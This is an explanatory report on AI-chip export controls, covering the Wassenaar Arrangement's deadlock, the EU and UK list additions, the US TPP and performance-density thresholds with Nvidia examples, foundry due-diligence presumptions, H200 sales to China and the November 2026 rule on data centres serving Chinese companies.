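The EU's 2025 update, which combines Wassenaar's December 2024 list with the EU's own additions, shows the same pattern for the year before. In electronics and computers, the only substantive change to the agreed entries seems to be a new specification for very fast oscilloscopes. The new entries for chips, chipmaking tools and quantum computers all have numbers in the 500s, which the EU uses for its own additions.

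The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea in the chair. No outcome was public by 5 December.

The deadlock also affects countries outside the group. Malaysia and Singapore model their control lists on the agreed lists, so they can't copy an entry from there if Wassenaar never adopts it. That probably helps explain why Malaysia had no list entry for AI chips in July 2025 and had to use its catch-all clause.

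### The lists that go further

Some members responded by agreeing on the text of new controls among themselves and adding it to their national lists. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Under US pressure, the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced machines by ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography equipment. In September 2024, BIS introduced controls on quantum computers and certain chip technology in an effort to harmonise with "like-minded countries". Exporters can send many of these items without a US licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls, which gives other governments a reason to adopt them too.

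The EU's step in 2025 was larger because it put such controls into Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, the common list that binds all 27 member states. The Commission may update this list on its own authority, but only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted. Normally these come from a consensus in Wassenaar or a similar regime. This time, the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". That gave the Commission a legal basis that did not require Russia's agreement. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025.

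For AI, the most important addition is 3A501.a.16, which covers any integrated circuit with a TPP of 6,000 or more, equivalent to 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The H200 is far above this threshold. The RTX 5090, the gaming GPU in the external box that CBP classified as a computer part, also exceeds it, at about 6,700 on Nvidia's published figures. The entry has no exemption for consumer products.

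A companion entry, 4A507, covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such a chip. Mounting an accelerator on a board or in a server can change its customs code, but the EU list controls it in all three forms.

A listing is not a ban, and general authorisations cover many exports to close partners such as Japan and the United States.

The UK followed a month later. The government laid regulations before Parliament on 17 November 2025, to take effect on 16 December, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025). EMSNow describes the new UK entries as similar to the EU's 500 series, so they very likely cover AI chips too.

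EU member states can keep national lists on top of the common one. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) summarises those of Finland, the Netherlands and Spain, of which only Finland's includes AI chips.

| List | AI chips | Other items close to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar | No usable entry; some AI servers exceed the APP threshold | Some chipmaking tools, including EUV lithography |
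| EU common list, since November 2025 | Yes, from a TPP of 6,000 | Chipmaking tools, quantum computers |
| UK, since December 2025 | Very likely, through similar entries | Chipmaking tools, quantum computers |
| Finland, national list | Yes, including GPUs and Google's TPUs | Related computers and technology |
| Netherlands, national list | No | Tools for lithography, deposition, etching and measurement |
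| Spain, national list | No | Chipmaking tools, quantum computers |
| Japan, additions of July 2023 | No | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |

A Dutch or Spanish company needs an authorisation to export AI chips because the common EU list applies to it directly. Finland's national list therefore matters mainly if it covers chips or technology that the common list leaves out.

Some European governments also have catch-all rules, as Malaysia does. Belgium's Flemish and Walloon regions, for example, require an authorisation if an exporter has grounds for suspecting that an unlisted dual-use item may serve one of the military or weapons uses named in the EU regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Such a rule could cover a chip just below the threshold, but only if the exporter has such grounds.

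The EU updated its list again on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports more entries for integrated circuits under 3A501 and for chipmaking tools, such as equipment for EUV lithography and for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium. Two such updates in just over a year suggest the EU now treats them as a normal way to add controls.

### Keep Wassenaar or build something smaller?

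György Molnár, who heads the Wassenaar secretariat, argues that its lists are "not only a global standard but a public good", because any country can use them, member or not. The secretariat regularly talks with 45 partner countries outside the group. This is a strong argument for keeping the existing lists, since customs officers, exporters and licensing staff in dozens of countries already use the same numbering and definitions, and even the EU's 500-series entries depend on them. A country such as Malaysia may also find it easier to copy a list that India and South Africa helped to approve than one written by a few American allies.

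The case for a successor to Wassenaar starts with its consensus rule. Hamamoto (2026), in *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain*, a column for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, points out that 42 participants meeting once a year have not kept pace with technologies that change by the month. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the US Commerce Department under President Obama, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 for a new regime among the countries that produce the key technologies. They considered the existing regimes, which were designed to stop the spread of particular weapons, poorly suited to broader strategic concerns about advanced technology. A smaller group could also include Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips and has little prospect of joining Wassenaar while Russia can block it.

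According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, the Commission also supports common action because it wants to keep individual member states from facing pressure alone, as the Netherlands did over ASML. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the EU's step "vital for the economic security of European companies". This argument supports shared European decisions, but not necessarily a new regime led by the United States.

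Members of a small regime would find it easier to agree on which items to control than on when to allow their sale. If Japan and the Netherlands both control a machine but only one of them blocks its sale to China, the buyer can go to the other if it makes a comparable product. CoCom dealt with this by giving members a say over each other's sales. Few governments would accept that today in their trade with China, which is a far larger customer than the Soviet Union ever was.

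The coordinated national lists already do part of what a successor to the Wassenaar Arrangement would do. They add controls on new technology without Russia's consent, and they leave Wassenaar in place for everything its members can still agree on. Their weakness is that each government sets its own thresholds and dates, so exporters have to check several lists, and buyers can look for a country whose list has a gap.

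## How do US rules decide which chips are controlled, wherever they are made?

The United States decides whether to control an AI chip based on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. A chip above the limits falls under 3A090, the entry for advanced chips on the US control list. The entry also applies to chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, because those factories depend on American tools and software.

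### The calculation

TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chipmakers count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. If the two multiplied numbers differ in bit length, the longer length counts. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

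BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Many chips work at several precisions, and the highest score counts. Adjusted Peak Performance, the Wassenaar measure, differs mainly in that it ignores everything below 64 bits.

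Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind most factories use at about 16 nanometres and below. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

| Entry | What it covers |
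|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | Chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre |
| 4A090 | Computers, circuit boards and components containing a chip from 3A090.a or 3A090.b |
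| ".z" paragraphs | Items under nine other entries that contain such a chip |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their performance density. The RTX 5090 gaming GPU has a TPP of about 6,700, so it does not qualify for this exemption.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to a processor. BIS added it to the list in December 2024, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. A typical HBM3 stack moves about 819 GB/s and takes up a little over 100 square millimetres, so its bandwidth per square millimetre is several times the limit. Paragraph .c covers loose stacks, which a Chinese company could mount beside its own processor. Once a stack is in the same package as a processor, and processing is the package's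 main function, only the processor's score matters.

The .z paragraphs cover items already listed under another entry. A server that encrypts data, for instance, may fall under an encryption entry, which normally allows generous exceptions. The original 2022 rule referred generally to any other listed item that met the chip thresholds. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that phrase with a .z paragraph in each of the nine entries, so that exporters could see which items were controlled. As on the EU list, an accelerator remains controlled when it is on a board or in a server.

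### Four chips

The table applies the test to four Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds. The die areas of the H20 and B300 are estimates. The H20 appears to use the same die as the H100, with much of it disabled, and the B300 has two dies, each close to the largest size that current equipment can print.

| | A100 (2020) | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit length | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
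| Speed, trillion operations per second | 312 | 296 | 1,979 | about 13,500 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 2,368 | 15,832 | about 54,000 |
| Die area, mm² | 826 | about 814 | 814 | about 1,600 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 2.9 | 19.4 | above 30 |
| Result | 3A090.a | Outside .a and .b | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The A100 is just above both limits in 3A090.a, which suggests that officials used it as their reference point. The B300's TPP is about 36,000 at 8 bits and about 54,000 at 4 bits. The higher figure counts, and it is more than eleven times the TPP limit.

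The H20 falls 32 TPP points short of one of the two tests in 3A090.b. It exceeds the other test's 1,600 TPP minimum, but that test also requires a performance density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is lower. Chips like this fall under a much less restrictive entry, 3A991.p, which ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists as starting at 8 trillion operations per second. Items in that entry generally need a licence only for a few destinations or for prohibited users and uses.

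### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

When BIS (2022) introduced controls on advanced chips in October 2022, a chip was controlled only if it met two conditions. It needed a score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s to and from other chips, not counting memory. The transfer rate matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links can leave those chips idle.

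Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, followed in 2023. Both kept essentially all of the arithmetic speed used for AI, and Chinese companies could buy them without a licence.

| | Link speed | TPP | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,992 | Controlled | Controlled |
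| A800 | 400 GB/s | 4,992 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 15,832 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 2,368 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Slower links turned out to limit the chips only modestly. BIS later wrote that certain chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published the engineering methods it used to work around the slower links.

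In October 2023, BIS dropped the link condition and added density. A TPP limit alone would have encouraged designers to sell smaller chips in larger numbers. Suppose Nvidia had cut the A100 design in half. Each half would have a TPP of about 2,500, well under 4,800, but two of them could do roughly the work of one A100. The density would still be 6.0, so 3A090.a would cover the half-size chip. It would not cover a quarter-size chip, with a TPP of about 1,250, but the buyer would need four times as many chips, along with the boards and cables to connect them.

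The density limits also make it expensive to sell a large chip that is slow on purpose. To stay outside both paragraphs, a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need more than 3,000 square millimetres of advanced silicon, or almost four H100 dies, and one with a TPP just under 2,400 would need more than 750. The H20 uses about 814 square millimetres and has a TPP of 2,368, almost the highest that a single die of its size can have without a licence requirement. To stay under the limit, Nvidia cut the H100's arithmetic performance by about 85%.

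But the test doesn't count memory bandwidth. The H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100's 3,350. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic, so the H20 is much better at running models than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. Such a letter imposes a requirement on one company without changing the published list. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. The US chip tariff also takes memory bandwidth into account.

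The RTX 4090 gaming GPU has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia also made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The 4090 D's density is above 5.92, but non-data-centre chips are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

A chip company needs to know the limit years before a product is ready, but knowing it also lets the company design a chip that falls just below. If the government wants China to have slower chips, a chip slowed to meet the limit can still serve that aim. The rule works poorly when a designer can cut the measured quantity without losing much useful performance, as Nvidia did with the A800. By that standard, the H20 was a partial success for the rule, since it is far worse than an H100 for training but competitive for running models.

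BIS could also revise the limits often. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023) cited press reports that BIS would update the controls at least once a year. Frequent changes are hard on exporters, some of whom had already complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule. They had also asked for more time before new rules take effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

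### Why a chip from Taiwan falls under US law

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of Nvidia's accelerators. Chips from its Arizona plant are subject to US export rules because they are in the United States. Chips from its plants in Taiwan may never enter the United States and may contain no American parts, so the US relies on the *foreign direct product rule* to control them.

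The rule covers advanced chips made with certain US technology or software, such as American chip-design programs, and chips from a plant that is itself a product of that technology or software. A single major component, such as an American etching machine on the production line, can be enough for a whole plant to count, so almost every advanced factory does. BIS considers it "extremely challenging" to make chips above the limits without US technology, software and tools. The rule would not reach a factory that used none of them, which gives Chinese chipmakers a reason to replace their American equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 changes kept the rule's worldwide reach, though not every shipment needs a licence.

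Under the older *de minimis rule*, a foreign-made product is subject to US rules if controlled US-origin parts, software or technology make up more than a set share of its value. The share is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran. Suppose a German company sells a $10,000 machine to China. The machine exceeds the limit if it contains $3,000 of American parts that would need a licence for China, but not if it contains $2,000.

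This allowance is little help to sellers of AI servers, because the direct product rule covers a server containing a controlled chip regardless of the value of its American parts. In November 2026, BIS also said the allowance does not apply to its new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, covered US-origin items remain under that control even after they are built into a foreign product.

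### What foundries and packagers must presume

TPP normally relies on the highest speed the chip's manufacturer advertises. This works for Nvidia, which wants customers to know how fast its chips are, but a front company trying to get a forbidden chip made has an incentive to understate the speed.

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may struggle to tell when a customer lies about a chip's performance. BIS explained in January 2025 that performance is hard to work out from a chip's design files, and that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse them. The customer can also order a modest die and have another company combine several of them in one package. In 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits.

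In the best-known case, a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was found in 2024 in an AI processor from Huawei, which was under US restrictions. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo.

Since 31 January 2025, foundries have had to start from the opposite assumption. They must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. The same applies to the outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) that package chips. The presumption covers many phone and network chips that are far too slow for 3A090, so the January 2025 rule provided three ways to overcome it:

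- **Trusted designer.** The chip's designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, and states that the chip is below the limits. "Authorised" designers from Taiwan and many US allies can do the same if the foundry reports on them to BIS. From 13 April 2026, under the 2025 text, they must also have applied for approval, and the status lasts only 180 days after they apply.
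- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging by an approved OSAT.** One of 24 listed companies packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting error.

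The company can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number its process can fit into each square millimetre. At 140 million per square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die has at most 28 billion, which is under the limit. Two such dies in one package have up to 56 billion, so the presumption stands. A company close to the limit can count from the design file instead, which usually gives a lower figure. For comparison, the A100 has about 54 billion transistors.

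Transistor count is a weaker measure of AI performance than TPP, but a factory can check it without trusting the customer. BIS expected the whole rule to lead to only about 375 extra licence applications a year, presumably because most customers of advanced foundries would qualify as trusted designers.

Companies can also design chips to stay under the transistor limits. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS closed both packaging routes to any designer that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to the article, BIS aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting AI chips into dies below the transistor limit, for production in South Korea or Taiwan.

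The change also affects legitimate business. 이 says small designers without approved status were the main users of the packaging routes, and sees a risk for Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packaging companies. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean.

Designers in Singapore or Malaysia can still apply for approval, but the 2025 rule bars companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China from the approved list. If that bar still applies, a Chinese company that wants a Taiwanese foundry to make an ordinary 7-nanometre phone chip cannot overcome the presumption that the chip is a data-centre accelerator, and the foundry would have to apply for a licence.

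## Where may controlled chips go, and who may use them from abroad?

A Japanese company can have ten thousand of Nvidia's best accelerators delivered to Osaka without a US licence. It needs a licence if it wants to put them in a data centre in Malaysia, or if it plans to rent enough of them to a Chinese customer, even from Osaka.

### The policy in December 2026

The EAR put countries into groups according to the US government's concerns about them. Group D:1 is for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes, and many countries are in more than one. The table shows how the groups affect chips under 3A090 and servers that contain them. A *presumption of denial* means that BIS will normally refuse a licence. Under *case-by-case review*, BIS considers each application without that presumption.

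| Who receives the chips | Licence |
|---|---|
| A buyer in China or Macau, for chips up to about the level of the H200, shipped from the United States | Required, with case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions |
| A buyer in China or Macau, for faster chips or for any controlled chip shipped from a third country | Required, presumption of denial |
| A buyer in another D:5 country, such as Russia or Iran | Required, presumption of denial |
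| A company in a third country whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau | Required, presumption of denial |
| A buyer in most other D:1 and D:4 countries, such as Saudi Arabia | Required |
| A buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Required, unless the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| A data centre anywhere that will supply a lot of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau | Required, with case-by-case review |
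| Anyone else, such as a German company in Germany | Not required |

The headquarters test stops a Chinese company from buying controlled chips through a subsidiary in, say, Ireland. Until November 2026, it did little to stop the same company from renting chips that an Irish company had bought.

### From the China controls to the Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips going to China. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added the headquarters test. BIS said both rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

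In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions based on three tiers of countries.

The top tier was the United States and fewer than 20 close partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy almost freely for use within the tier, though some had to sign a certificate first. According to JD Supra, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips outside these countries, and renting out access counted as a transfer. The certificate had to reach BIS before shipment if the order exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H200s.

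Most other countries were in the middle tier, each with a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Companies that met security standards could get more, and each year a buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H200s, that did not count toward the quota. The bottom tier was the D:5 countries and Macau, which still faced the presumption of denial.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the government wanted to create a "trusted technology ecosystem". Chip and AI executives told the government that the rule would hold back development, and EU officials feared losing access to chips because only some member states were in the top tier. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, objected in its formal comments (SIA (2025)) that the licensing system covered mainstream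 products, including some for consumers, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. The allowance for small orders addresses part of this complaint. But to deal with smuggling through a few countries, the rule made dozens of friendly governments compete for quotas.

Companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that time which parts still applied. Meanwhile, a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could buy top-end accelerators without a US licence.

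### The H20 decision and its reversal

The administration also changed its mind about chip sales to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the company said Washington had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China.

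By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia's sales of it in the following quarter were only about $50 million. In less than five months, the US government had gone from allowing sales of the chip to blocking them to taking a share of the proceeds, so a Chinese company planning a data centre had good reason to doubt that the supply would last.

### The conditions for selling an H200 to China

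President Trump cleared sales of the much faster H200 in December 2025. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It covers chips already on sale in the United States that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X just qualifies, while the B300 far exceeds both limits.

The exporter has to certify, with evidence, that:

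- the sale will not delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for US customers
- exports of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of what US customers have received for use in the United States, measured in TPP since the product's launch
- the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no barred party will get remote access to them
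- the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has listed any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran
- the buyer's site is physically secure
- an independent US laboratory will test every shipment in the United States before it leaves

If US customers have received a million H200s, for example, up to 500,000 can go to China. As American buyers move to newer chips, the US total of H200s will grow more slowly, and so will the number that can go to China.

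The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and checks the chips' speed, memory and links. This should catch an exporter who labels faster chips as H200s. The testing gives no information about what happens to the chips in China, where enforcement depends mostly on the buyer's promises and whatever checks the Chinese government allows.

A less noticed condition applies to buyers that rent out computing power, as Alibaba and Tencent do. They must not transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from publishing an open-weight model it trained on licensed H200s.

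The policy covers only exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan must first enter the country, where they are subject to the 25% duty.

### What Nvidia has sold

Few chips shipped in the first six months, although by May the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped.

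By this time Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, each with Chinese approval. According to James, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) notes that in late August Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China.

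In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before her announcement, and that new US rules had come out the day before it. Morrison Foerster's account of those rules mentions no change to the January policy, so exporters can apparently still apply for a licence.

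At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips. That is roughly consistent with AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which says that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

The same article cites two unnamed people for a far larger number, about 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. At the same price, those would be worth $18 billion, over seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. The estimate may be too high, or the stock may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold or that other companies sent there. The difference matters because 600,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10^26 operations in about five days. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips are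 there, a US licence can no longer hold them back.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The interim final rule that BIS published on 19 November, effective the same day, closed off much of the renting and added licence requirements for five countries. BIS (2026) stated in a press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the 132-page rule came without the usual advance notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

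#### Licences for five countries

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone there will divert the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in the US system and export bans on the companies involved.

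The licence requirement does not apply if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the supplier reports the transaction. Microsoft could therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian, German or Japanese competitor would need one. The US government can more easily investigate and punish companies based in the United States, which is a reasonable basis for treating them differently. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

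This exclusion covers only the destination requirement. If Microsoft's data centre were going to rent enough computing power to a Chinese company, the rule's other main provision would still apply.

#### Data centres with Chinese customers

That provision is an *end-use control*, a licence requirement that depends on how an item will be used. Section 744.24 of the EAR now requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre in any country if the sender has "knowledge" that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS reviews applications case by case.

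Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. Under this rule, chip exporters and data centres are expected to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership, since a company in Singapore that rents 1,000 H200s, for example, may have a parent in Shenzhen.

Export controls continue to apply after chips are delivered. Suppose a Thai data centre buys 2,000 H200s under a licence to serve local banks, and two years later offers half of them to a Chinese AI company. The operator needs a new licence before making that change, and would need one even if someone else had originally bought the chips.

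An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several connected data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that "linked data centres" count together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator provides a Chinese customer with 500 H200s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but if the sites are linked, their combined total of about 14.2 million TPP does.

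BIS is less clear about how to count several customers. Its introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. Ten start-ups with 80 H200s each would exceed the threshold if all Chinese customers count together, but none would come close if each counts alone. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the counting method among the main issues for companies to raise in their comments.

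"Commercial recommender systems" are exempt. These choose which videos, posts or products to show each user, and BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, which depends on recommendations and also develops large language models. The same accelerators can do both kinds of work, so the operator needs a way to tell which its customer is running. A contract can forbid other uses, but the operator will struggle to detect a breach if it can't inspect the customer's software.

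Data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to pass the threshold:

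12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

They would fill 95 servers with eight accelerators each. It takes only about 220 B300s, at about 54,000 TPP each, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks.

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the speed of these 758 chips. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of this, or 3 × 10^17. The time to perform 10^26 operations is then:

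10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

If the developer could do all the work at 8 bits, training would take a little over five years. Either way, nobody would train a model of that size on a cluster at the threshold. To finish in 100 days at 16 bits, the developer would need about 29,000 H200s, nearly 40 times as many as in that cluster.

The rule restricts far more than training runs at the 10^26 level. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours to train its V3 model. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so a customer just under the threshold could repeat that run in about five months. A Chinese company that wants to train a V3-class model in a few weeks, or a larger one at any speed, would need a licensed data centre.

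BIS also wants to restrict the *running* of advanced models, but the threshold limits this less. Eight H200s have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A customer just under the threshold could run 94 copies of that model, a substantial service but a small one for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

A low threshold makes sense if BIS expects customers to split their orders. A Chinese company could rent 757 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model across the sites without fast links between them, but it could run experiments or serve users at each one. The threshold also depends on capacity and not on the length of the rental, so renting 800 H200s for a week counts as significant, while renting 700 for three years does not.

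### Why renting was open before

Export law traditionally applies to things that move, but a chip in a rented data centre stays in place while the customer sends in data and gets results back. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces BIS's policy on such remote use to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS repeated this in 2014. It took a similar view of software on a US server that foreign users could operate but not download.

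These opinions predate the renting of accelerators to train large language models. By the 2020s, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent thousands of them abroad, unless another control applied, such as one on military use. BIS had begun to address these rentals through the certificates in the Diffusion Rule and the lists of remote users in the January 2026 policy. But the Diffusion Rule never came into use, and the January policy covered only licensed sales to China and Macau.

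The new rule keeps most of the old legal position. It controls the delivery of chips to a data centre, or a later change in their use, and Wiley concludes that it narrows the earlier opinions without entirely reversing them. Renting from a data centre inside the United States still seems to fall outside section 744.24, because moving a chip from California to Virginia is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country.

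Lawyers disagree with BIS about what the law allowed before this rule. Wiley writes that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would need a licence. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for chips going to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with customers headquartered in China.

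The disagreement probably depends on whether a chip that a Malaysian operator bought for a Chinese tenant was already "for" a Chinese company. If it was, some past deliveries needed a licence that nobody requested, and the companies involved could face penalties. Otherwise, they did what BIS had told the industry it could do. The 2009 and 2014 opinions give the companies a good argument, at least where the tenant did not own or control the hardware.

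The 90-day deadline raises a related problem, because an operator that only continues an old contract may not be exporting or transferring anything, which makes it harder to say what the licence would be for. That may be why BIS threatens these operators with restrictions on future supplies. The threat could still work, since a data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will lose customers.

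### Should the United States sell to China?

Huang argued for years that American companies should compete in China, and in April 2026 he called giving up the market "a disservice to our country". Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also build on its software, which makes switching harder. Sales help pay for Nvidia's next designs, and the duty raises some public money, though at most about $600 million on $2.4 billion of chips. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers get those customers and the experience of serving them.

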